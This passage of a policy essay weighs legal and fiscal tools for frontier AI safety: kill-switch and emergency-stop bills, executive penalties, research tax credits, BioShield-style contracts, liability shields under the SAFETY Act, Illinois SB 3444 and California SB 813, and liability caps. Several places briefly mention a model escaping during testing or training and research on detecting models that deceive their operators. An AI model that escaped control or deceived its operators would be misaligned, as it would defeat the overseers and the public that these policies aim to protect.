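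The bill's wording is less clear than this criticism suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. The government could argue that a model nobody can contain already presents such a risk, even if the disaster might be years away. The developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the disaster itself is near. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying which meaning it intends.

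The thresholds cause a similar difficulty. Baker Botts notes that no incident developers have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. The government could still halt a model after a small incident, but it would have to show that the next one could plausibly be much worse.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so it might fall outside the bill on both grounds.

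Congress could instead require developers to take part in government testing before releasing their most powerful models, with daily fines for those that refuse. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers a 2025 proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to do this. The government would not have to prove an emergency to keep an untested model off the market. However, testing before release would not stop a model from escaping while its developer is still training it.

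### The state of the bills

The FRONTIER Act has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. The original bill would bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but that she has not released the full text.

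She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Like the liability bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

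Anthropic's draft was still private in November, when Baker Botts described it as one of several competing proposals. The News International reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks. The new Democratic majorities will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for safety rules in both parties but uncertainty about the timing and scope of any law.

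### Punishing executives

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, though they may not have known that it skipped a safeguard. The executive who chose to skip it may already have collected a bonus for finishing on time. Personal penalties would give that executive a reason to be careful even if the company couldn't afford to pay a judgment. Companies can often cover an executive's legal costs, and sometimes a fine, but the executive would have to serve any prison sentence personally.

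The FRONTIER Act's prison sentences apply only to people who wilfully defy an order to stop. An executive who ignored warnings and caused a catastrophe before any order arrived would not face them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a 20-year sentence for anyone who develops superintelligence. This would ban the technology rather than penalize building it carelessly, and a court would need a precise definition of superintelligence to enforce it.

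Deepwater Horizon shows how hard it is to punish individuals after an accident. Prosecutors charged two BP rig supervisors with manslaughter but later dropped the charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received probation, and a jury acquitted the other. Another jury acquitted a BP vice-president accused of lying about the flow of oil. BP's chief executive lost his job, but nobody went to prison for the disaster.

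Two weeks before the BP explosion, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men, but the case ended differently. Prosecutors showed that the chief executive, Don Blankenship, had received frequent reports from the mine and put production ahead of safety rules. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break those rules, and he served a year in prison. The rules were specific and the company had broken them repeatedly, so prosecutors did not have to prove he caused the explosion.

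Under a British law in force since 2016, a senior bank manager whose reckless decision causes the bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years, but nobody has been convicted. It would be harder to convict an AI executive of recklessness, because experts still disagree about which precautions work. Broad criminal liability might also discourage engineers from writing down their concerns, since those records could later be used to convict their bosses or themselves.

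Narrower crimes avoid much of this difficulty. A law could punish executives who lie to an evaluator, conceal an escape, destroy records or defy an order to stop. A prosecutor could prove any of these without knowing how likely a catastrophe was. The law could also require a named executive to certify each year that the company's safety reports are accurate, as American law has required chief executives to do for financial reports since 2002. The executive would then have a reason to ask questions before signing, and could not easily claim afterwards that nobody had told them about a problem.

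## The case for subsidies: paying for safety that the market does not reward

A government can fine a developer for leaving out a known safeguard, but not for failing to invent a new one. Research into new safeguards is expensive, and most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for the research.

Suppose there are five frontier developers, each rich enough to pay for any accident it causes. One of them could spend $100 million on a better way of detecting when a model is deceiving its operators. The method would reduce each developer's expected liability by $30 million, for a total of $150 million. But the developer that did the research would gain only $30 million, because its rivals could copy the result, so it does not do the research. Since a developer is liable only for harm done by its own models, liability gives it no reason to count the harm its research would prevent at other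 companies.

Trout adds that most of the cost of such research comes at the start, before anyone knows whether it will work. A mutual insurer could make the developers share that cost, but he still considers public grants essential.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar gap between what a developer earns from making its model safer and what the businesses that use the model gain. Suppose ten travel agencies would each gain $1 million from a chatbot that stopped giving their customers bad legal advice. Each agency negotiates its own fee, so a developer with half the bargaining power would collect $5 million of the $10 million, and would not make an improvement that cost $7 million. A subsidy of just over $2 million would make the improvement profitable. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes. A developer could expect to recover even less of the benefit of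 preventing one, because most of the people it protected would not be customers.

### Project BioShield

Hardly anyone buys smallpox medicine in a normal year, so drug companies have little reason to develop it. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004 to create a market for such products. The act drew on a fund of $5.6 billion over ten years for medicines and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. The government could agree to buy a product up to eight years before it was ready. It would pay almost nothing until the company delivered, so the company took most of the risk of failure.

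| Product | Main early contract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New anthrax vaccine (VaxGen) | $877.5 million for 75 million doses, 2004 | Government cancelled in 2006, with no doses delivered |
| Botulism antitoxin (Cangene) | 200,000 doses, 2006 | Deliveries from 2007, approval in 2013 |
| Safer smallpox vaccine (Bavarian Nordic) | About $500 million for 20 million doses, 2007 | Deliveries from 2010, approval in 2019 |
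| Smallpox drug tecovirimat (SIGA) | About $430 million, 2011 | Deliveries from 2013, approval in 2018 |

VaxGen was a small company with no product on the market, and its vaccine proved unstable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that officials had signed the contract when the vaccine was at a very early stage. VaxGen had accepted unrealistic terms, and nobody had told it at the outset what tests the vaccine would have to pass for emergency use. The failure cost taxpayers little money but set the country back two years.

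Most large drug companies stayed away, and small ones struggled to pay for years of development with only the promise of a later sale. In 2006 Congress let the government pay up to half of a contract's value as the company reached agreed milestones. This brought in more companies but moved some of the risk back to taxpayers. Congress also weakened its guarantee by moving or cancelling about $2.3 billion of the original fund. Since that fund ended in 2013, Congress has approved the money year by year.

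Buying a product once did not keep the country prepared. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread in 2022, the national stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses of the newer smallpox vaccine in the country, because millions had expired. Regulators had approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat based on studies of infected animals and safety tests in healthy people, because researchers cannot infect people with smallpox to test a drug. In later trials, tecovirimat did not heal mpox patients faster than a placebo. It might still work against smallpox, but the government will not know until there is an outbreak.

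BioShield produced medicines that the market would probably not have supplied. A government could use the same kind of contract for AI safety tools that it can describe and test, such as software that screens orders for dangerous DNA. It could not yet write such a contract for a method of controlling models more capable than today's, because nobody knows how to test whether such a method works.

### Grants for stronger electricity grids

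Subsidies are simpler when engineers already know what to buy. America's infrastructure law of 2021 provided about $10.5 billion for a grant programme to strengthen and modernise electricity grids, for example by burying power lines or replacing wooden poles. One $2.5 billion part of the programme has rules against paying for work that companies would have done anyway. A grant must pay for work beyond what the company had already planned for that year, and cannot exceed what the company spent on such work over the previous three years. Large utilities must match the grant with their own money. Companies that rely on subsidies also take a political risk. The Trump administration cancelled some of the programme's grants in 2025.

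### Tax credits for AI safety

In *Racing to Safety*, the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax system to pay for AI safety. They say AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. The ratio depends on what counts as safety, but few people dispute that the gap is large.

Their scheme starts with a tax credit for safety research. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft, lists work that could qualify, including training staff in secure design, testing models against attack and studying how they reach decisions. The model for the credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed, but the act also gave each drug seven years without direct competition, so the increase cannot be attributed to the credit alone.

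Buyers of safer AI products would also receive a credit, much as buyers of efficient appliances have. An independent body would certify the products, perhaps against standards from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Finally, the government would take back tax benefits from developers whose systems proved unsafe and spend the money on public safety research. The draft also included tax surcharges on unsafe companies. Taking back benefits is a weak threat on its own, because a developer that had received $60 million in credits could lose only that amount, and one that had never claimed any would lose nothing.

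*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 per cent tax credit. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on safety than in the previous year, publish its findings, and maintain a public plan for managing dangerous capabilities. Tying the credit to publication addresses the problem of rivals who benefit without paying, since the public pays part of the cost and everyone can use the findings. But a developer with a commercially valuable discovery might prefer to give up the credit to keep it secret.

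The incentive's value depends heavily on how it is drafted, as the group's own example shows. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and in return owes no tax on $10 million of its income. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, that would save it $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill.

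### Catalytic regulation

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, includes the tax credits in a wider programme of rewards. Businesses and individuals might get a 10 per cent credit on what they pay for certified AI services. Because foreign developers would also want their American customers to qualify, the credit could influence companies that American regulators cannot easily reach. But it could be very expensive, at $6.5 billion a year if every customer of a developer with $65 billion of annual revenue qualified. It would also make AI cheaper, so people would use more of it, which could add to the danger.

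The government could also favour safer developers when it buys AI, and give them faster security clearances and access to public data for safety research. This would cost less, but much of it would matter only to developers that wanted government work. Arbel would also require companies with patents on safety methods to license them to rivals for modest royalties, so that the methods spread and their inventors still earn something.

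He also expects prestige to matter, and suggests a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public ranking of safety achievements. He points to a voluntary federal workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about half their industries' averages. But the programme admits only workplaces with good safety records, so much of that difference probably existed before they joined. Still, a medal would cost almost nothing and might help a developer recruit researchers who care about safety.

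### What a 30 per cent credit would change

In the running example, a safeguard costs the firm $200 million a year and saves it only $25 million in expected liability. With a 30 per cent credit, the firm would buy a safeguard that cost $30 million and saved the same $25 million, because it would pay only $21 million. But it would still refuse the $200 million safeguard, which would cost $140 million after the credit even if all of the original cost qualified. If most of that cost came from delay, the credit would make little difference.

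| | All spending | Mostly delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, equipment and computing | $200 million | $20 million |
| Profit lost by releasing models later | None | $180 million |
| 30 per cent credit | $60 million | $6 million |
| Cost to the firm after the credit | $140 million | $194 million |

A credit above 87.5 per cent would solve the problem in the first column. In the second, even a 100 per cent credit would leave the firm $180 million worse off before counting its $25 million saving.

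The government could pay for the lost profit too, but it would have to guess what an unreleased AI model would have earned, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate. It would also have to pay for any lead the developer lost to a rival. That lead could be worth far more than the profit if developers see enormous value in being first, which is an assumption in a model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

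Arbel's case for the credit concerns research more than delay. He argues that orphan drug companies had plenty of money, and that their credit changed only which project they funded next. AI developers could likewise give safety teams more people and computing power without postponing a release. OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but Arbel writes that the team received 1 to 2 per cent. A credit might have made breaking that promise more expensive, and the research might eventually have produced safeguards that caused less delay.

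### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

Some governments already subsidise the computing power that AI developers use for both capability and safety work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the effect of making computing power cheaper. Each firm decides how much to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a firm's chance of winning the race, while spending on safety makes a disaster less likely. If a disaster happens, no firm wins a prize and every firm suffers losses.

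The effect of cheaper computing power depends on how much harder safety becomes as models improve. Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety. The price of computing power then falls enough for the firm to quadruple what it puts into both performance and safety, which doubles the model's performance and the output of its safety work.

| If doubling performance makes safety | Odds of avoiding disaster | Chance of disaster |
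|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as hard | 12.7 to 1 | 7.3 per cent |
| Twice as hard | 9 to 1 | 10 per cent |
| 2.8 times as hard | 6.4 to 1 | 13.6 per cent |

Jensen and colleagues find that identical competing firms do not move enough of their computing power into safety to change the rule. Cheaper computing power still makes them safer only if safety work keeps up with the problem. In the third row, a tax on computing power would reduce the danger and a subsidy would increase it.

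A moderate subsidy to one firm can also backfire, because its rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up. This can happen even when the subsidized firm is the more cautious one. An enormous subsidy has the opposite effect, because the rivals can no longer compete and the leader has room to be careful. But the government would have created a near-monopoly, and would have to trust it. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer over a range of assumptions but did not prove them mathematically.

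A summary of their follow-up work, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares more targeted policies. A discount on computing power used only for safety research does more good than a general discount, because it makes safety cheaper relative to performance. A subsidy on all of a developer's spending does better still if the developer receives it only when an auditor certifies that its plans will meet a safety target. A developer that falls short loses the whole subsidy, so the policy works much like a fine. The target applies to the developer's safety after it receives the money, which stops a previously careful company from taking the subsidy and then racing.

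Developers may still offset part of the safety gain by developing faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents an illustrative model in which three racing developers face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the developers kept to the same speed, that chance would fall to 63 per cent. In the model they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. These numbers are not forecasts, but a subsidy that improved safety research could similarly lead developers to speed up.

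### What governments spend now

Governments spend very little on AI safety compared with the companies' revenues. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best funded of its kind, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024, and Canada has promised C$50 million over five years for its own. These budgets total roughly $105 million a year, or about 14 hours of Anthropic's revenue at the rate reported in August 2026. The institutes spend part of the money on testing models and advising officials, so less than this goes to research.

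Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions, began in 2025 with £15 million and had about £27 million by February 2026, some of it from companies. The British research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to research on mathematical guarantees of AI safety. The US defence research agency DARPA offered nearly $30 million in prizes and awards in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built AI systems to find and fix flaws in important software.

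No official total exists, partly because governments disagree about what counts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also mentions a $25 billion pledge from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation for causes that include protecting society from AI's dangers. The foundation has not said that all the money will go to safety, but even a tenth would be more than twenty times the three institutes' combined annual budgets.

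### Would the money buy more safety?

A company can claim a research credit by relabelling work it already does. Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese tax cut for companies that spent enough on research, and estimated in 2021 that about 24 per cent of the research spending these companies reported was other expenses relabelled as research. Companies could easily exploit the American proposal in the same way, because its eight categories include data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", which could describe much ordinary product development.

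Developers could claim a subsidy by relabelling ordinary work as safety research. With a 30 per cent credit, a developer that relabelled $1 billion of work would collect $300 million. Arbel argues that it would be irrational for developers to risk their reputations by diverting modest subsidies into capability research they already have every reason to fund, but relabelling does not require them to divert anything. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would require detailed records and outside checks, which would help. The tax authority would still need experts who could tell a safety experiment from a product test, and Narotzki notes that it may not have them.

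Even honestly labelled safety research can make AI more commercially useful. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Subsidizing such work could speed up the race between developers that made the subsidy necessary. The government could reduce this risk by paying mainly for work with less commercial value, such as independent attempts to break a developer's safeguards.

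Even genuine safety research may need no subsidy if the developer would have done it anyway. Haykel's example applies the credit to all $40 million of the developer's research. If the developer had spent $39.9 million the year before, the credit would cost taxpayers $10 million for an extra $100,000 of research. According to *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, the existing American research credit rewards only spending above a historical benchmark, at a rate of 11.1 to 15.8 per cent. The benchmark should not be just the previous year's spending, because a company that did more research this year would then receive a smaller credit next year.

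Many taxpayers would also object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies not to endanger the public. Critics already call the cap on nuclear liability a hidden subsidy, and an AI credit would be an explicit one. OpenAI is also seeking more help with ordinary research. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports its request that the research credit cover more of the computing power that companies rent. One answer to taxpayers' objection is to give grants to universities and independent laboratories instead, though their researchers often lack access to the most capable models. Tsoy suggests recovering part of the subsidy through higher taxes on the companies.

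Arbel argues that Congress might pass rewards when it would not pass restrictions. The record so far offers little support for this. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported a campaign to include the 25 per cent credit in that year's tax bill. Congress left it out, but once again let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, whether or not the research improved safety. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety duties. By August 2026, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner were proposing to withdraw a tax break for data centres, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

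He makes a stronger case that subsidies could prepare the way for mandates. If public money helped produce a reliable way to contain a model, a regulator could require every developer to use it, including those that had never applied for a credit.

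## The case for limiting liability in return for safety measures

A government can offer developers protection from lawsuits, rather than money, in return for taking precautions. This costs taxpayers nothing at first, but if a protected developer causes an accident, the victims may have to bear the loss.

### Benefits the developer does not collect

Developers usually earn only part of the value their products create, so making them pay for all the harm could keep useful products off the market. Suppose a developer could sell a model that helps hospitals diagnose patients. After running costs, the model would be worth $3 billion a year to patients, hospitals and the developer combined, and its mistakes would cause an expected $1 billion a year in harm, for a net gain to society of $2 billion. But competition keeps the price low, so the developer would earn only $600 million a year. If it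 had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $400 million a year, so it would not sell the model.

Protection from liability would bring this model to market, but it would do the same for models that do more harm than good.

| Yearly figures | Diagnosis model | A less useful model |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit, including the developer's profit | $3 billion | $800 million |
| Developer's profit before liability | $600 million | $600 million |
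| Expected harm | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Effect on society | Gain of $2 billion | Loss of $200 million |
| Sold under full liability? | No | No |
| Sold with full protection? | Yes | Yes |

A subsidy of just over $400 million for the diagnosis model would avoid this problem, which is why Weil prefers subsidies to protection. But the government would have to know which model deserved the money.

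The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. If the $1 billion of expected harm came from a rare disaster like the one in the running example, a developer worth $50 billion would expect to pay only $50 million a year, so it would sell either model even without protection from liability.

A careful developer should owe nothing under negligence law, but juries make mistakes, and no court has yet settled what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer. Suppose a careful developer earns $100 million a year from a model, and each year there is a 1-in-200 chance that a jury wrongly orders it to pay $30 billion. The expected cost is $150 million a year, so the developer would withdraw the model. Protecting this developer from liability would do little damage to safety if someone could reliably tell careful developers from careless ones.

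A promise of protection from liability can also persuade developers to accept inspections that legislators are unwilling to impose. But the protection is worth only as much as the liability it removes, which is $50 million a year for the firm in the running example. That firm would accept a $30 million audit to get it, but not buy the $200 million safeguard. A state that wants developers to join a voluntary scheme should therefore make it easier to sue the ones that stay out.

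### The SAFETY Act of 2002

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies were reluctant to sell security technology for civilian use because they feared lawsuits, according to a Department of Homeland Security fact sheet (DHS, 2016). A bomb detector that missed a bomb could lead to claims far larger than its price, and most of the people it protected would have paid the seller nothing. This made a good case for limiting sellers' liability, and Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to do so.

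The Act offers two levels of protection. To grant the first, called designation, the department reviews evidence that the product works and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. The seller cannot owe more than that amount. Victims cannot claim punitive damages, or damages for distress unless someone suffered physical harm, and courts reduce victims' awards by whatever they receive from other sources, as the consultancy Petrone Risk's *SAFETY Act* explains.

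The second level, certification, requires the department to find that the product will perform as intended, conform to the seller's specifications and be safe to use, according to a procurement clause in CustomsMobile's *Safety Act Block Designation/Certification (FEB 2009)* (2009). The seller can then use a defence that normally protects companies building to the government's own specifications. Victims can defeat this defence only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when applying for certification. The protections at both levels apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security declares the event an act of terrorism.

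Companies were slow to use the scheme at first. The department approved three technologies in 2004 and 84 in 2006, according to Nextgov's *Safety Act awards continue, although slower* (2007). FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009) counts 240 by the end of 2008. Government Executive's 2006 count included 14 sensors for detecting airborne biological and chemical agents, and 12 technologies and services for finding weapons at airports. An undated department web page, *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation*, puts the later total above 1,000 and mentions the security programme at the Soldier Field stadium. Companies clearly value the protection, but these totals do not measure how many of the products they would have sold without it.

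The best-known lawsuit over the Act followed the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, when a gunman in a hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed 60 people at a concert below. The company that provided security at the concert had SAFETY Act certification. MGM argued that the certification also protected MGM, because the department reads the Act as allowing claims only against the seller, not its customers. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. The Secretary had never declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM agreed in 2019 to settle for up to $800 million, before any court had decided whether the Act applied.

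The Act might already apply to some AI safety tools. The regulations in Chan Robles' *6 C.F.R. PART 25* cover information technology designed to prevent terrorism or limit its harm, so software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences could probably qualify. A general-purpose model would be much harder to approve. Officials can test whether a detector finds explosives, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and it can help cause a disaster as well as fail to prevent one.

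### Illinois's SB 3444

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over the largest disasters. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways: someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

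A developer would not be liable for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing a model, and, on release, publish a summary of its test results and precautions. It could skip both documents for a model that it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

Neither document would have to show that the model was safe. The protocol would summarise how the developer tested for danger, which results would concern it and what it might do about them. The protocol would also have to cover "whether and how" outsiders assessed the risks, so a developer could comply by stating that none did. The developer could remove trade secrets from both documents. A developer that was careless but not reckless would keep its protection, and a court usually finds recklessness only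 if a company knew of a danger and ignored it. Weak tests would help a developer in court by leaving less evidence that it knew of a danger.

The threshold would also have produced strange results. If a careless developer's model contributed to 90 deaths and no other injuries, the families could sue, but if it contributed to 100, they could not. The bill kept liability for ordinary accidents, even though the argument about lost benefits is strongest there, and removed it for catastrophes, where developers already pay too little.

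Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February 2026. OpenAI backed it, which PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) calls a notable shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills. The Senate extended the committee's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). It had not moved again by July (BillTrack50, 2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits and had the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

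### Dean Ball's private certifiers

A more demanding version would protect only developers that satisfy an outside inspector. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

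Ball thinks a single government regulator would be too easy to influence. Doctors and lawyers might lobby it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competed with their work. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly, citing the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has struggled with old computer systems despite bipartisan support. Private certifiers could raise money from philanthropists and adopt new technology faster. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

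The government would still have to judge the certifiers, and so would need some of the expertise that Ball expects it to lack. But supervising a handful of certifiers would be easier than writing and updating every technical rule.

Ball would have certifiers examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because developers now change their models almost every week. Certifiers might check how well a developer detects illicit requests, or whether users can bypass its models' safeguards.

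Ball's plan leaves more liability in place than SB 3444 would have. A certified developer could still owe damages if its model escaped during testing, since no customer would have misused it. But the developer is often the party best able to prevent misuse. Ball describes AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day, and argues that it would be unjust to leave the whole problem to the police and taxpayers. Under his plan, the certifier's standards would largely replace the threat of lawsuits as the developer's reason to prevent such frauds, so those standards would have to be good.

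### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a similar plan in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The first draft went further than Ball's plan by protecting everyone involved with a certified model, including businesses that used it, from claims for injury or property damage. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

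The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee warned that businesses would avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm on purpose.

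McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless evidence showed otherwise. The presumption gave developers little extra protection, because victims suing for negligence already have to prove carelessness.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit |
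|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | None in the official summary |
| Signed in September 2026 | Court can consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case |

By January 2026, the bill summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included even the presumption. TechNet, an industry group, then complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". By July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of voluntary standards, one for meeting the law and one for exceeding it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not possibly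 understand every industry that uses AI.

Governor Newsom signed a much smaller law on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) omits the commission and any protection from lawsuits. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. California's trial lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence.

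### Who chooses the certifier

Competition between certifiers could improve their methods, but it could also lower their standards, because a developer that expects one certifier to fail it can hire another. The Judiciary Committee raised this conflict of interest in 2025 and noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier. With so few frontier developers, a certifier might depend on one for much of its income.

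The signed version of SB 813 deals with part of this problem. Auditors can charge the developer market rates, but they must stay free of its control and cannot accept payment that depends on the audit's result. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a more lenient one the following year.

A better solution is for a regulator to assign the certifier and pay it from a common fund. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, they assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI safety is harder to measure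 than pollution, so rechecking would be less reliable. Anthropic has also proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A state could also cancel the liability protection of all a certifier's clients if it revoked the certifier's licence. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

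### Caps for certified developers

Kierans and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which a federal body would certify developers that document their risks properly. To encourage developers to join, the scheme would cap their liability, so they would pay for harm only up to a fixed amount. Kierans and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability as a model. But reactor owners have to follow federal safety rules and carry insurance whether or not they want the cap, so the Act is weak evidence that a cap can draw companies into a voluntary scheme.

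The effect of a liability cap on safety depends on what a developer must do to qualify for it. The firm in the running example and a larger firm worth $300 billion are both strictly liable and pose the same risk, which each could halve with a $200 million safeguard. The table shows each firm's expected liability plus the cost of the safeguard, with and without a $20 billion cap.

| Yearly cost to the firm | $50 billion firm | $300 billion firm |
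|---|---|---|
| No cap, no safeguard | $50 million | $300 million |
| No cap, with the safeguard | $225 million | $350 million |
| Cap, no safeguard | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cap, with the safeguard | $210 million | $210 million |

If the firms could get the cap by publishing a report, neither would buy the safeguard. The cap would also leave them less reason to buy cheaper precautions. Halving the risk would save the larger firm $10 million a year in expected liability with the cap, compared with $150 million without it.

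If certification required the safeguard, the larger firm would join, because its expected cost would be $210 million, less than the $300 million it expects to pay without the cap. The risk of disaster would halve, but if the disaster happened anyway, its victims could collect only $20 billion instead of $300 billion. The smaller firm would not join or buy the safeguard, because it expects to pay only $50 million without the cap.

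The SAFETY Act partly solves the problem of compensation by requiring sellers to carry insurance up to the limit of their liability. Insurers would struggle to provide $20 billion of coverage for AI, so developers might have to pool their money as reactor owners do. A risk tax on losses above the cap would restore the incentive the cap removes, but it would have to apply to every developer. Otherwise developers could avoid it by staying out of the scheme. A voluntary scheme would still do nothing about the smaller firm, which would buy the safeguard only if the government required it or changed what the firm had to pay.

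## Can the risk be estimated well enough?

In the running example, the firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, but nobody knows the real figure for any frontier developer. A wrong estimate could defeat the purpose of a risk tax. If the government believed the chance was only 1 in 10,000, it would charge $95 million a year instead of $950 million. The $200 million safeguard would then save the firm only $47.5 million in tax and $25 million in expected liability, so the firm would not buy it. If the government instead believed the chance was 1 in 100, it would charge $9.5 billion a year, which could force a worthwhile business to close.

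### What each tool requires someone to know

Other tools depend less on this number.

| Tool | Who has to know what |
|---|---|
| Risk tax or insurance premium | Before any harm, the government or insurer must estimate the probability and size of the loss |
| Strict liability | After the harm, a court must find out who caused it and how much damage it did |
| Negligence | The court must also decide which precautions were reasonable |
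| Punitive damages for near misses | After a small accident, the court must estimate the chance of a catastrophe |
| Resilience standard | Before any harm, a regulator must know which measure works and how to test for it |
| Fine | An inspector must be able to observe that the developer broke a rule |

Strict liability still requires an estimate of the risk, but the developer makes it instead of an official, and may guess too low. A regulator setting a standard can work with a rough estimate of the risk, but has to know how much a safeguard would reduce it (by half, for example).

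### Reactors, hurricanes and frontier models

Insurers have long experience with reactors and hurricanes, and the risks of both are easier to assess than those of a frontier model. In the table, a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

| | Nuclear reactor | Hurricane | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
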